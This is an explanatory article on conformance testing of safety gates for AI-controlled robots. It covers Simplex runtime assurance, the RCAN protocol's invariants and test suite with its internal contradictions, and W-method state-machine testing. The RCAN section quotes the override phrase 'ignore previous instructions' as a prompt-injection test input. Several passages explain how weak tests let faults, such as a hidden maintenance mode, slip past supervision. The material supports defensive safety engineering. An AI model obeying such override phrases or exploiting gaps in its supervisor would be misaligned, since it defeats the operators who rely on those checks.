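# Conformance testing against safety architecture specifications for AI-controlled robots: what it proves and what it leaves open

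## What does it mean for an AI-controlled robot to conform to a safety architecture?

A safety architecture specification states which checks, stops and approvals must come between a robot's decisions and its motors, and in what order. A conformance test compares a particular robot's behaviour with those requirements. Both ideas predate artificial intelligence. Engineers test compilers and telephone equipment against written standards, and factory machines had emergency stops before they had computers. Both now have a new use because some robots' behaviour comes partly from a learned component, which is trained on data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Nobody can read such a component line by line and work out what it will do, so designers surround it with parts whose behaviour they can state in advance. Conformance tests mostly check these surrounding parts.

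The term "safety architecture specification" covers open protocols such as RCAN, companies' design documents for their own machines, and research architectures such as the one in *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025), which is built around a rule that the robot must stop at once when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. There does not seem to be a single accepted standard by that name, so a claim that a robot "conforms" means little until the maker names the document and its version.

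### An example: the warehouse robot

A hypothetical wheeled robot with one arm carries plastic totes between shelves and a conveyor. It has one camera on a mast, another on its wrist, and a laser scanner near the floor that measures the distance to whatever is ahead. A vision-language-action model controls the robot. Models of this type turn images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements, so one model can handle a broad range of tasks, as *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes.

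A gate sits between the model and the motors. It is a small program on its own computer that allows each command, blocks it, or escalates it, which means handing the decision to a person or a simpler safety system. Here, the person is an operator at a desk, and the robot contacts them by radio. A red emergency stop button cuts power to the motors without going through the model's computer or the gate's.

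The robot also needs a safe state, a condition it must reach and hold when something goes wrong. Its safe state is standstill, with the wheels braked, the arm motionless and the gripper closed on whatever it holds. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a ground vehicle can come to rest, while a fixed-wing aircraft may have to fly safe circles instead.

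Its specification has four rules:

1. Every motor command passes through the gate.
2. When the scanner reads less than 0.5 m, the gate brakes the robot into the safe state, and the robot stays there until the operator releases it.
3. The arm may enter a shelf bay that a worker has logged into only after the operator approves. Ten seconds of silence counts as a refusal.
4. If the radio link drops for more than two seconds, the robot goes to the safe state.

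The logged-in worker in rule 3 is an escalation condition: a condition under which the robot must stop acting alone.

### One command, from camera to motor

When an operator types "put the blue tote on the conveyor", the command goes through checks in a set order, called the control flow, before the robot carries it out, blocks it or escalates it.

The cameras deliver images and the joint sensors report the arm's position. A specification can already impose a check here, for example by requiring the robot to stop if an image is more than a fifth of a second old.

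The model turns these inputs into movements. In *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), the model controls an arm and outputs a "chunk", a short run of actions. Each action consists of six numbers for how far the hand should shift and turn, plus a command to the gripper. The warehouse robot's model adds wheel speeds. A specification can set few requirements for the inside of the model, but it can limit the range of the numbers and how long a chunk stays valid. A gate that examines only the first action in a chunk lets the rest through unchecked. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes a filter that acts at every time step, before the robot executes the action.

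The gate then compares the command with the scanner reading and the speed limit. Some gates alter commands as well as blocking them. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* wraps the robot's hand and each obstacle in an imaginary ellipsoid and searches for the smallest change to the action that keeps the ellipsoids apart. If no such change exists, it falls back to an emergency stop. The warehouse gate is cruder and never alters a command.

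If the tote is in a bay that a worker has logged into, the gate holds the command and sends the operator an approval request. The specification must define what happens while the robot waits and what happens if nobody answers.

Last, the motor controllers turn the command into electric current. They can enforce their own limits on speed and force. The emergency stop also acts at this stage, after everything else.

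The emergency stop and the 0.5 m stop are safety functions because a failure of either would raise the risk of injury. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective control systems like these working correctly. The main standards grade safety functions by the reliability and rigour required. The grades are called safety integrity levels (SIL) in IEC 61508, automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) in ISO 26262 and performance levels (PL) in ISO 13849.

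### A simple part that supervises a complex one

The warehouse robot uses the Simplex architecture, a common form of runtime assurance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists three components. A high-performance controller can be as complex as its designers like but has no guarantees. A high-assurance controller keeps the system stable and safe but may perform less well. A decision module switches between them. In the warehouse robot, these are the model, the braking routine and the gate.

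Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. She runs them in separate virtual machines, allows the fast program only to rearrange the list (never to add, delete or change an item), and sets a timer. If the fast program finishes in time, a quick pass down the list checks the order. If it is late or the order is wrong, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and the proof would still hold if a human replaced it.

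The gate that checks a robot's commands cannot work out in a few milliseconds whether an arm movement is the correct one for a blue tote. Sha instead has the gate check a weaker condition, that after the command the system would still be within the region from which the simple controller can keep it stable. The gate rejects any command that might take the system outside that region and allows all others without establishing that they are correct.

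Hobbs and colleagues formalize this using *x* for the current state of the system and *u* for the complex controller's command. The monitor predicts the next state and passes *u* through unchanged if that state is in the safe set. Otherwise, the backup command replaces *u*. The main task is choosing the safe set, which has to be smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which is unsafe even though it has not hit anything. For a vehicle heading straight at an obstacle, at distance *d* and speed *v*, with brakes that slow it at a rate *a*, the safe states are those with *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. The backup must also keep the system inside the safe set from any point within it. If the safe set and the backup meet these conditions, no accepted command can put the robot in a state where braking cannot prevent a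 collision, as long as the real brakes match the model.

Checking the supervisor does not get harder as the supervised part grows. Hobbs and colleagues add that nobody has to repeat the check when the supervised part changes, which suits a model that its owner retrains every few months. Aviation already has a published standard for this pattern, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers the pattern as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that are hard to certify by traditional methods, and it provides for upgrades to the complex function after the initial certification. The standard mainly covers drones, not warehouse robots. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the arrangement as separating capability from authority, in that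 the learned controller supplies the skill but has power over the machine only while the monitored conditions hold.

The pattern has also worked with a human in the complex role. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that an automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

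All this holds only if the complex part cannot interfere with the simple part. Sha names three properties that must be verified: faults in the complex part must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, show what the first two require on a real rover. They treat the neural network as untrustworthy by definition and run it under Linux, while sensing, motor control, the monitor and the safe controller run in a separate domain. Both domains share one chip, and a hypervisor (a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems) keeps them apart. They separate the domains partly because the software and chips that speed up neural networks are designed for good average speed and can deliver individual results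 late.

Runtime assurance can create problems of its own. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable. According to *Intervention-Robust VLA*, an intervention can also push a vision-language-action model away from the behaviour in its training demonstrations, so a gate that blocks one bad movement may cause an odd one next. False alarms can lead people to disable the system. One pilot in the F-16 programme thought that a single needless pull-up would probably be enough for pilots to switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues also ask "who checks the checker?", and the usual answer is to keep the checker small enough to check. They caution that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the part it supervises.

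### Conformance, verification, validation, certification

People use these four words loosely, often for each other. On the warehouse robot they come apart.

**Conformance** means that the robot follows its specification. For example, testers put a box 0.45 m in front of the robot and check that it brakes. They remove its antenna and check how it responds within two seconds. They log a worker into a bay, send the arm there and leave the resulting request unanswered. These tests cover the whole robot, not the model alone. Zheng and colleagues stress this because failures often come from a sequence of decisions that each looked reasonable, and a high benchmark score for the model does not rule out such failures.

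**Verification** means checking whether the design is free of errors. Hobbs and colleagues define it as determining whether a system meets its requirements, so conformance testing is one part of it. The rest includes analysis and proof, and covers situations that no tester set up. Suppose the robot must never run into a rack. Its top speed is 1 m/s, its brakes slow it by 1.5 m/s every second, and the gate takes 0.1 seconds to react. The robot travels 0.10 m before the brakes engage and 0.33 m after. The total of 0.43 m is less than the 0.5 m at which rule 2 triggers the gate, so the design is sound. If the brakes slowed it by only 0.9 m/s every second, it would need 0.66 m. The gate would still trigger at 0.5 m, so the robot would conform to rule 2 but hit the rack because of the design error.

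**Validation** checks whether the specification is right for the use, and here the robot fails. Whoever wrote rule 2 was thinking of racks, which stand still, but the warehouse also has people in it. Suppose a worker comes round a corner and walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The scanner reads 0.5 m, the gate reacts on time and the brakes work perfectly. The two still collide about 0.2 seconds later, with the robot moving at more than 0.8 m/s, although no part broke any rule. Repeating the conformance tests or adding more of them would produce more passes, because the mistake is in the specification they test against.

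The repair is not obvious either. The gate would have to trigger at about 1.7 m for the robot to stop completely before the worker reaches it, but then the robot could not get near enough to a shelf to pick anything up. The designers have to change something else, perhaps the speed limit in aisles where people walk.

**Certification** means that an authorised body has attested that the robot meets a stated set of criteria. It is one form of conformity assessment, which covers any procedure that shows a product meets stated requirements. The maker (first party), a buyer (second party) or an independent organisation (third party) can do the assessment. An outside laboratory has less reason to overlook a bad result and may well run the tests more carefully. But if the maker gives it the same four rules and asks only whether the robot obeys them, the laboratory will put a box in front of the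 scanner, see the robot stop, and record a pass.

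## What does a conformance suite for robot safety test?

A tester could check the warehouse robot's four rules in an afternoon. A specification for many kinds of robots is longer, and its writers cannot know every machine it will be used on. RCAN, an open protocol for sending commands to robots, is a useful example because anyone can read both its safety requirements and its tests. It is a small project, not an industry norm, and its home page, RCAN's *The Open Standard for Robot Safety*, shows a count of one registered robot. According to RCAN's *The open protocol for AI-accountable robotics* (2026), Craig Merry designs and maintains the protocol and hopes to eventually pass it to an independent foundation. Its reference implementation is OpenCastor, open-source software that runs a robot from a Raspberry Pi 5, a low-cost single-board computer.

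RCAN only specifies. Software on the robot has to enforce the rules, and on the warehouse robot that job would fall to the gate.

### Seven invariants and eight steps

RCAN's *§6 Safety Invariants* lists seven properties that every implementation must maintain:

1. Local safety always wins. No remote command can get past the robot's own safety checks, its limits or an emergency stop.
2. Losing the network triggers a safe stop within one "latency budget", a time in milliseconds set in the robot's configuration file.
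3. The robot logs every command and configuration message, with the sender, the time and the outcome.
4. The robot limits how many commands each role can send.
5. Control sessions expire unless somebody explicitly renews them.
6. Messages with the priority SAFETY skip the rate limits and go before all others.
7. Before passing an instruction in ordinary language to a language model, the robot scans it for prompt injection, which is text written to make a model disregard its orders.

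Under version 1.2 of the RCAN specification, a guest can read the robot's status and send up to ten messages a minute, a user can drive the robot, a leasee can control it for a limited time, an owner can change its configuration, and a creator has full control of its hardware and software. A person's role is not supposed to affect safety, and even a creator cannot turn off the rule that stops the robot when it loses its network connection. But the table of roles lists "safety override" among the creator's permissions, so a careful tester would repeat the safety tests from a creator's account.

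RCAN also fixes the control flow, in eight steps:

1. Check the sender's token, a digital pass that proves identity.
2. Check that the sender's role permits the command.
3. Apply the rate limit.
4. Scan for prompt injection.
5. Compare the model's confidence score with the minimum for that kind of action (the confidence gate).
6. Wait for a person's approval, if the action needs one.
7. Write the log entry.
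8. Pass the command to the motor driver.

If the log entry came last, a crash in mid-movement could leave no record of the command that caused it. If approval came before the confidence gate, people would spend time reviewing commands that the software was about to reject.

None of the eight steps checks for an emergency stop. In OpenCastor, a separate module does this by checking the robot's state before each call to the language model, according to RCAN's *SIL / PLe Safety Integrity Declarations*. But a command can then wait for approval, for up to 30 seconds in RCAN's example configuration. If someone triggers the emergency stop during the wait and the owner approves the command without noticing, the robot must not move, so the software has to check again just before executing the command. A tester can try this in about a minute. "Emergency stop" here means a software state, because RCAN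 doesn't cover physical hardware such as the warehouse robot's red button.

### The 19 tests

RCAN's *Conformance Test Suite v1.2* has seven tests at Level 1 (Core), six at Level 2 (Safety) and six at Level 3 (AI Accountability). The levels are cumulative, so an implementation that claims Level 3 must pass all 19.

Level 1 mostly tests communication, and a robot could pass it without any means of stopping. Three tests check the format of the robot's network address, and a fourth checks that the robot announces itself correctly on the local network. The other three check that a guest cannot send a driving command, that log entries have all the required fields, and that the software rejects a malformed message before acting on it.

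The tests that bear most directly on safety are at Levels 2 and 3:

| What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Sends a command while the emergency stop is active | The software rejects the command |
| Lets the heartbeat time out | The software enters the safe-stop state and logs the network loss |
| Sends a command with confidence 0.3 to a gate with a minimum of 0.5, set to "block" | The software rejects the command |
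| Sends the same command to the same gate, set to "escalate" | The software holds the command and puts it in a queue for a person |
| Sends an action that needs approval | The software holds the action |
| Approves the action as an owner | The action goes ahead |
| Approves the action as a guest | The software refuses the approval |

The emergency stop test matters for a robot whose model sends actions in chunks. If a worker triggers the stop halfway through a chunk, the model has no information about it and will keep sending the rest. To pass, the software has to reject a command sent after the stop with the error code COMMAND_REJECTED. The suite's list of error codes also contains EMERGENCY_STOP, for a robot in an emergency stop state. An implementer could reasonably choose that code, and the software would then fail the test even though the robot stayed still.

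A heartbeat is a small message that one machine sends at regular intervals to show that the link still works. The expected result of the heartbeat test is a change of state and a log entry, with no time limit and no mention of the wheels. OpenCastor also has another heartbeat, from the AI to the rest of the software, so a tester has to be sure to cut the right one. RCAN's *Safety Conformance* gives the AI heartbeat a default limit of ten seconds.

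The two confidence tests use the same input and differ only in the gate's setting. They show that the software compares the model's confidence score with that setting and acts on the result, but not whether the score is meaningful.

The approval test compares an owner with a guest, the lowest role. RCAN lets only owners and creators approve, so the difficult cases are users and leasees. A program that checked only that the person was not a guest would pass the test and let any user approve a dangerous movement. Such cases could easily arise in practice, because RCAN allows a simpler set of roles for human staff in which "operator" corresponds to leasee. The warehouse robot's operator, whose job under rule 3 is to approve arm movements, would need an owner's account to do so under RCAN.

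One of the remaining tests at these levels sends a message containing "ignore previous instructions", which the software must block. A filter that looked only for those three words would pass. The other tests concern records: whether tampering with the log is detectable, whether someone can verify the log offline, whether entries name the AI model behind a command, and whether the model's reasoning stays hidden from people without the right permission.

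RCAN supplies a script, check_l1.py, that runs the Level 1 tests on a live robot. For Levels 2 and 3 it supplies only a file of inputs and expected results, and implementers must write their own harness, the program that feeds in the inputs and compares the results. The script therefore covers none of the tests in the table. One honest implementer might write a harness that sends the low-confidence command over the network to a complete robot, while another might call the gate's code directly with the number 0.3. Both harnesses would report a pass if the gate worked and was connected, but only the first would detect a gate that was not connected to the rest of the robot.

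The seven invariants cover rate limits, session expiry and the priority of safety messages, but none of the 19 tests checks them. RCAN's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 Alignment* (2026), a document for US government buyers, states that the suite has test cases for session expiry and safety priority, but the published list has neither. No test involves an obstacle either, so the warehouse robot could pass the entire suite with its laser scanner unplugged. RCAN's specification does recommend that robots with depth cameras make an emergency stop when something is too close.

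### Contradictions in the specification

To write a test, someone must turn a sentence of the specification into an input and an expected result. If two competent people cannot agree on the expected result, the specification has a fault, and they have found it before switching on a robot. The test report should list such faults separately, because neither "pass" nor "fail" describes them. If a tester picks one reading without reporting the ambiguity, the fault stays hidden, and another laboratory may fail a robot that the first one passed.

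RCAN requires a robot to trigger a safe stop within one latency budget of losing its network connection, but it recommends a heartbeat timeout of two latency budgets before triggering the stop. In the example configuration, the budget is 3 seconds, so the recommended timeout is 6 seconds. At 1 m/s, the speed cap in another RCAN example, the robot would travel 3 m under the requirement and 6 m under the recommendation before it began to brake.

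The two statements are compatible if the clock starts when the robot detects the loss. But then the robot could keep driving for six seconds before detecting the loss and another three before starting to stop. That is a poor reading of a safety rule, and it would set no limit on how long detection may take.

A tester should cut the link at a known moment and record the time until braking begins and the time until the robot stands still. These measurements are valid under either reading of the specification. In deciding whether the robot passes, the tester should give the mandatory requirement precedence over the recommendation, so a robot that begins to brake after six seconds fails. The test report should add that the implementer had followed RCAN's advice, and the maintainer should correct that advice. Until then, implementers can set the timeout well below one budget. They should also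 note that the budget is set in the part of the configuration that describes the AI model, so an owner who raises it to accommodate a slower model also gives the robot longer to stop.

RCAN's *Physical AI Safety. At the protocol layer* contains an example configuration with minimum confidence scores for different actions: 0.90 for manipulation, 0.85 for navigation and 0.50 for an emergency stop. According to a comment beside the last figure, emergency actions are "always considered", but the gate refuses any action whose confidence is below its threshold. If the model is unsure whether it sees a person in the aisle and requests a stop with confidence 0.4, the gate would block the stop.

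The confidence gate might also block a stop from a human. A person who presses "stop" in an app sends no confidence score, and RCAN's *§16 AI Accountability* treats a missing score as a failure wherever the owner has set up a gate. The priority rule does not clearly prevent this, since software can process a message before all others and still refuse it. RCAN exempts emergency stops from checks on the robot's clock and on how well the sender has proved their identity, but it does not list an exemption from the confidence gate. Gates may apply only to messages of the type COMMAND, in which case the threshold in the example would not affect emergency stops sent as another type.

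A tester can find out by loading the example as published and sending two stops, one with a score of 0.4 and one with no score. The robot should stop both times, because an unnecessary stop delays a tote carrier by a few seconds, while a refused stop could injure somebody. If the robot keeps moving, the tester should report a hazard, even though the implementer followed the example exactly. Even if it stops, the example is misleading and RCAN should remove the threshold.

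**Escalation.** In the test suite, a low-confidence command at a gate set to "escalate" goes into a queue for a person. RCAN's rules for the same setting instead require the software to resubmit the command to the next higher "brain layer" (another part of the AI), or block it if there is no higher layer. Software that follows the rules therefore fails the test. This matters more than a wrong error code, because another AI layer is neither a person nor a simpler safety system. A tester cannot settle the conflict, so the maker has to state which behaviour the robot has. For the warehouse robot, only the queue would do, because its rule 3 requires a person.

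One Level 3 test requires the log entry for every AI command to include a confidence score, but RCAN requires software to omit the score if none is available, so that nobody records a made-up 1.0. If the warehouse robot's model outputs movements without a score, its makers can follow the rule and fail the test, or compute some number to pass, which is worse for anyone who later relies on the log.

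The specification rejects only scores below the minimum, so a command with confidence 0.5 should pass a gate with a minimum of 0.5. But RCAN's *Changelog* records a fix in version 1.2 that made the gate reject scores exactly at the threshold. The suite tests a confidence of 0.3, which is too far below the threshold to show which rule a gate follows.

When nobody answers an approval request in time, RCAN's main procedure drops the command, but a setting described on the same page lets the command go ahead. No test covers either case, so a robot could pass every approval test and still treat an operator's silence as consent, which the warehouse robot's rule 3 forbids.

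The specification states that implementers *may* set up confidence gates, but *AI Decision Accountability at the Protocol Layer* (2026), the RCAN Working Group's brief for standards committees, states that operators *must* set minimum scores. If a robot arrives without gates, the tester can add one and run the two confidence tests. The result then describes what the software can do, but the customer still receives a robot without gates.

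### Later versions and outside results

RCAN's specification has reached version 3.2.2, but the newest public conformance suite seems to be v1.2. Since version 1.7, the specification has required Level 2 implementations to attach a watermark, a code that identifies a command as AI-generated, and to let anyone verify it. Suite v1.2 does not test for this, so a robot can pass all the Level 2 tests without meeting the specification's current definition of Level 2.

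The definitions of the levels also vary between documents. Level 2 is called "Safety" in the suite and "Secure" in the current text, and the document for US government buyers places human approval at Level 2, although the suite tests it at Level 3. Level 4, which several pages mention, is called "Registry" in the current text and concerns the public register of robots. *Closing 17 RCAN v2.2 compliance gaps in one sprint* (Merry, 2026) describes different levels in OpenCastor's own checking tool, where Level 4 covers the origin of the robot's software and Level 5 covers digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Merry's own robot, Bob, holds Level 5, which shows that the signatures work but not whether Bob stops faster or more reliably than a Level 2 robot.

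RCAN lists seven safety invariants in §6 but five on another page. The shorter list adds a requirement that a robot stay stopped until an operator clears the emergency stop, and it omits the requirement to stop when the network connection is lost. A maker who claims to meet "all the safety invariants" therefore needs to say which list they mean.

Version 3.0 added timing tests to supplement the suite. RCAN's *§23 Safety Benchmark Protocol* times four paths through the software and requires 95% of runs to finish within a set limit, which is 100 milliseconds for an emergency stop and 2 milliseconds for the confidence gate. By default, the benchmark runs each path 20 times with simulated inputs and no robot attached, and only the emergency stop has an option for a live robot. This makes it easy to notice when a software update has slowed something down. The benchmark does not include the stop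 on network loss, so the conflict between one latency budget and two remains untested. The home page also names two newer conformance tracks, "Gateway Authority" and "HIL Runtime Safety", whose results come from the makers themselves.

No independent test results appear to be public. RCAN's *Implementations* marks OpenCastor and the project's two official software kits as verified against the official suite. The two community entries, including Bob, are self-reported. The foundation that is supposed to verify robots independently did not yet exist as a legal entity when RCAN published its *Robot Registry Foundation Governance Proposal*. Counts of automated tests are no substitute for independent results. RCAN credits an early March 2026 version of OpenCastor with more than 6,248 tests, while Merry gives 255 for the version of 29 March, so the figures presumably count different things.

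Conformance testing for older protocols has safeguards that RCAN lacks. LIN is a low-cost network that connects parts inside cars, and BSI's *Protocol conformance test specification* for it is meant to produce identical results on different test systems. CANopen connects devices inside machines. According to CAN in Automation's *CANopen CC conformance test tool*, any developer can test a device in advance, but only CAN in Automation runs the official laboratory that approves it. With RCAN, the implementer writes the harness for every test above Level 1, and nobody else repeats the tests.

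The most informative result available comes from the project's audit of its own software. In March 2026, Merry reported that an audit of RCAN's software against version 2.2 of the specification had found 17 gaps, including missing message fields and missing tools for tracking which robot had passed authority to which. He calls them gaps rather than bugs because the system worked, and the project closed them all in one sprint. Because the audit checked the software against each requirement in the text, it could find gaps that suite v1.2 has no tests for. But Merry maintains both the specification and OpenCastor, so he is likely to read an ambiguous sentence the way he meant it, while someone building a robot from the text alone would have to ask whether "escalate" means escalate to a person or to another AI.

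## When do passed tests prove that the specified control flow is preserved?

Unlike an audit such as Merry's, a test suite only samples behaviour. As Edsger Dijkstra remarked, testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain why in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test in any finite suite has *N* inputs, a faulty program can behave correctly for the first *N* inputs, go wrong after that, and still pass every test.

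Such a program has to count its inputs, though, which takes memory. If a tester knows that the program has too little memory to do this, a finite test suite can prove the program correct. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design*, turned this idea into a procedure now known as the W-method. Vaandrager and Melse credit M. P. Vasilevskii with discovering it independently. Chow claimed the method only for program control structures that a finite state machine can model. The control flow through a gate is a good candidate for such a model.

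### The gate as a state machine

A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. When it receives an input, that input and the current state alone determine its output and its next state, which may be the same as the current one.

A simplified version of the warehouse robot's gate has four states and six inputs. An ordinary command needs no approval, but a gated command needs the operator's because it would move the arm into a bay that a worker has logged into. "Owner approval" means the operator has approved the command, "heartbeat loss" means the radio link has dropped, and "reset" means the operator has released the robot after a stop. The red button still cuts the power independently of the gate, and it also sends the gate an "emergency stop" signal. To keep the table small, it omits a seventh input, a scanner reading below 0.5 m, which would have the same effects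 as heartbeat loss.

| Input | Normal | Awaiting approval | Safe stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command | "executed" | "busy" | "refused: safe stop" | "refused: emergency" |
| Gated command | "held" → awaiting approval | "busy" | "refused: safe stop" | "refused: emergency" |
| Owner approval | "nothing pending" | "executed" → normal | "nothing pending" | "nothing pending" |
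| Heartbeat loss | "braking" → safe stop | "braking" → safe stop | "no change" | "no change" |
| Emergency stop | "power off" → emergency stop | "power off" → emergency stop | "power off" → emergency stop | "power off" |
| Reset | "no change" | "no change" | "released" → normal | "released" → normal |

Where a cell has no arrow, the gate stays in the same state. The top row matters most for testing because an ordinary command gets a different reply in each state, so a tester can send one to find out which state the gate is in.

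### The W-method, step by step

The tester restarts the gate before each test, so that it begins in the normal state, and then does three things:

1. **Reach a state.** The normal state needs no input. A gated command leads to awaiting approval, a heartbeat loss to the safe stop, and an emergency stop to the emergency stop state.
2. **Try an input.** From each of the four states, the tester tries each of the six inputs and compares the reply with the table.
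3. **Probe.** The tester sends an ordinary command to find out where the gate ended up.

For example, one test consists of a heartbeat loss, a reset and an ordinary command. The replies should be "braking", "released" and "executed". If the last reply is "refused: safe stop", the gate reported a release but remained in safe stop. Without the last command as a probe, the tester would have seen two correct replies and recorded a pass.

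Four states with six inputs each make 24 combinations. The method adds one test of the probe alone, making 25 sequences. Four of these are the beginnings of longer ones, so a tester can drop them and run the other 21.

Most machines need more than one probe to tell their states apart. *Overview of Test Coverage Criteria for Test Case Generation* (2022) describes the general method, which uses a "characterization set" (W), a set of input sequences such that, for any two states, at least one sequence produces different outputs. The tester repeats every test with every sequence in W, so a machine is much less work to test if a single reply reveals which state it is in. An implementer can often arrange this by adding one status message.

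### From 25 passes to a proof

Suppose the gate's program has at most four states and passes all 25 sequences. The program gave four different replies to the probe after the four opening sequences, so it has at least four states, and therefore exactly four. Its reply to the probe identifies which state it was in. The other sequences show that every input in every state produces the right output and leads to the right next state. The program therefore has the same table as the specification and will respond correctly to any sequence of the six inputs, however long.

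The proof covers cases that nobody tested, such as an approval that arrives after someone has triggered the emergency stop. None of the gate's 25 test sequences contains a gated command, an emergency stop and an approval in a row. But one sequence shows that an emergency stop during the wait for approval leads to the emergency stop state, and another shows that an approval in that state gets the reply "nothing pending". If the gate has only one emergency stop state, an approval must get the same reply in the untested case.

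The theorem also covers programs with more states than the specification. If the specification has *n* states and the program could have at most *m*, the tester inserts every possible sequence of up to *m* − *n* further inputs before the probe. Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines*, use a simple lemma to explain why this is enough. Trying every input from all the states reached so far either reaches at least one new state or shows that none are left, so each extra state lengthens the inserted sequences by at most one input.

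With this addition, a program passes the suite if and only if it behaves exactly like the specification, provided that several assumptions hold:

- The program is deterministic, so the same inputs from the same starting point always give the same replies. A gate with two processes racing each other may not be.
- The specification gives a reply for every input in every state, and no two of its states behave alike.
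- The restart is reliable. It must return the program to its initial state every time, and a program that keeps a setting on disk may start somewhere else.
- The program accepts the same inputs as the specification and has at most *m* states.

The last assumption defines a fault domain, which is the set of faulty implementations assumed to be possible. A test suite is *m*-complete if it detects every faulty implementation with at most *m* states.

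For a specification with *q* inputs and a single probe, the number of sequences is at most (1 + *nq*)(1 + *q* + *q*² + … + *q*^(*m*−*n*)). The gate has *n* = 4 and *q* = 6. The last column below assumes that each sequence takes 30 seconds, including the restart.

| Extra states | Sequences, at most | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 13 minutes |
| 1 | 175 | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | 1,075 | 9 hours |
| 3 | 6,475 | 2.2 days |
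| 4 | 38,875 | 13.5 days |

These are upper bounds because the formula counts some sequences twice. Without duplicates, 175 becomes 151 and 1,075 becomes 907, but each extra state still multiplies the number of sequences by about six. A simulation can run many tests at once on many processors, but Huang and Peleska note that tests on the finished hardware have to run in physical time, so faster computers do not shorten them.

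A program proven to match the table also reproduces any mistakes in it, and this table has one. If the radio link fails during an emergency stop, every gate that passes the tests returns "no change" and keeps no record of the failure. The operator's reset then puts the robot in the normal state, although the link may still be down.

### The maintenance mode

Suppose a programmer adds a maintenance mode so that technicians can move the arm without asking the operator each time. The gate enters this mode after someone resets an emergency stop. The mode looks like the normal state, except that gated commands go through without approval. It is not in the specification, and it stays active after the technician leaves.

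All 25 sequences pass. The relevant one sends an emergency stop, a reset and an ordinary command, and the program correctly replies "executed" to the last. Finding the fault requires sending a gated command after the reset, but the suite always sends its probe, the ordinary command, at that point. The suite was built for a program with four states, and this one has five. Allowing for one extra state gives 175 sequences, including one that sends an emergency stop, a reset, a gated command and the probe. The program fails that sequence because it replies "executed" to the gated command when it should reply "held".

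A slightly better-hidden mode escapes that suite as well. If the technician has to press reset three times after the emergency stop, the program needs two more states to count the presses. The program then passes all 1,075 sequences in the suite for two extra states, and only the suite for three will catch it. Edward Moore described such machines in the 1950s and called them combination locks. The number of tests has to grow so quickly because a tester who doesn't know the combination has to try every possible one.

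Extra states also arise by accident. If the program stores a held command in a variable and does not clear it when an emergency stop arrives, there are two emergency stop states, one with a stored command and one without. The gate replies identically to the probe in both. But if the operator then sends an approval, a case the 25 sequences seemed to have settled, the gate replies "nothing pending" in the state without a stored command and sends the stored movement to the arm in the other.

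Vaandrager and Melse doubt that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs can usually set a small limit on the number of states. Each true-or-false variable in a program can double that number. One such variable could give the gate eight states instead of four, which is the bottom row of the table and would take almost two weeks to test. A counter that overflows after a month of use would add far too many states to test this way.

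### Two ways to justify the limit

Vaandrager and Melse assume a limit on how far away the program's extra states can be, rather than on how many states it has. Their fault domain contains every machine in which the tester can reach every state with one of the opening sequences followed by at most *k* further inputs. They prove that the suites of the W-method and some related methods detect every faulty machine in this much larger domain.

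By their formula, the gate's 175 sequences cover machines with up to 25 states, compared with five under the classic theorem. The 1,075 sequences cover up to 151 states instead of six. Suppose the program fails to clear the held command after either a heartbeat loss or an emergency stop. It has six states, one more than the classic theorem allows for 175 sequences. But both extra states are one input away from "awaiting approval", so the suite is certain to find the fault. Vaandrager and Melse give a larger example, a model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP server with 55 states and 13 inputs. With *k* = 2, the domain contains machines with up to 9,309 states.

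The 1,075 sequences still miss the three-press maintenance mode, because it lies three inputs away from the emergency stop. Vaandrager and Melse raise the question of how often the faults in real programs are close enough, and it remains open. They cite an experiment in which Hübner and colleagues planted bugs in a speed monitor and an airbag controller. The W-method's suites found clearly more of these bugs than conventional random testing did, even among bugs outside the fault domain. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) proves a version of the W-method's theorem for a wider class of machines, with a similar assumption about distance.

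The alternative is to count the program's states from its source code. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, do this for a supervisor much like the warehouse gate. It monitors a work cell in which a person and a robot share a bench and a spot welder, and it reacts when, for example, the person comes near the active welder. Their software generates the supervisor's code and a reference machine from the same verified design. The code generator is too complicated to verify, so they test the code it produces. An automatic analysis of the source code checks that it has the same number of states as the reference machine. If it does, passing the test suite amounts to a proof that the code and the reference machine behave identically.

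The same analysis covers numeric inputs. A state machine has a short list of inputs, but a laser scanner can report thousands of distances, so Gleirscher and Peleska group readings that satisfy the same conditions and test one from each group. For rule 2 on the warehouse robot, the groups would be "less than 0.5 m" and "0.5 m or more", and a tester might choose 0.3 m and 2 m. If the programmer had typed 0.4 by mistake, the gate would pass both tests but fail to respond to a box at 0.45 m. The analysis therefore also checks that each condition in the code matches the reference. A tester who cannot see the code should at least test on both sides of each threshold, as close to it as the sensor allows.

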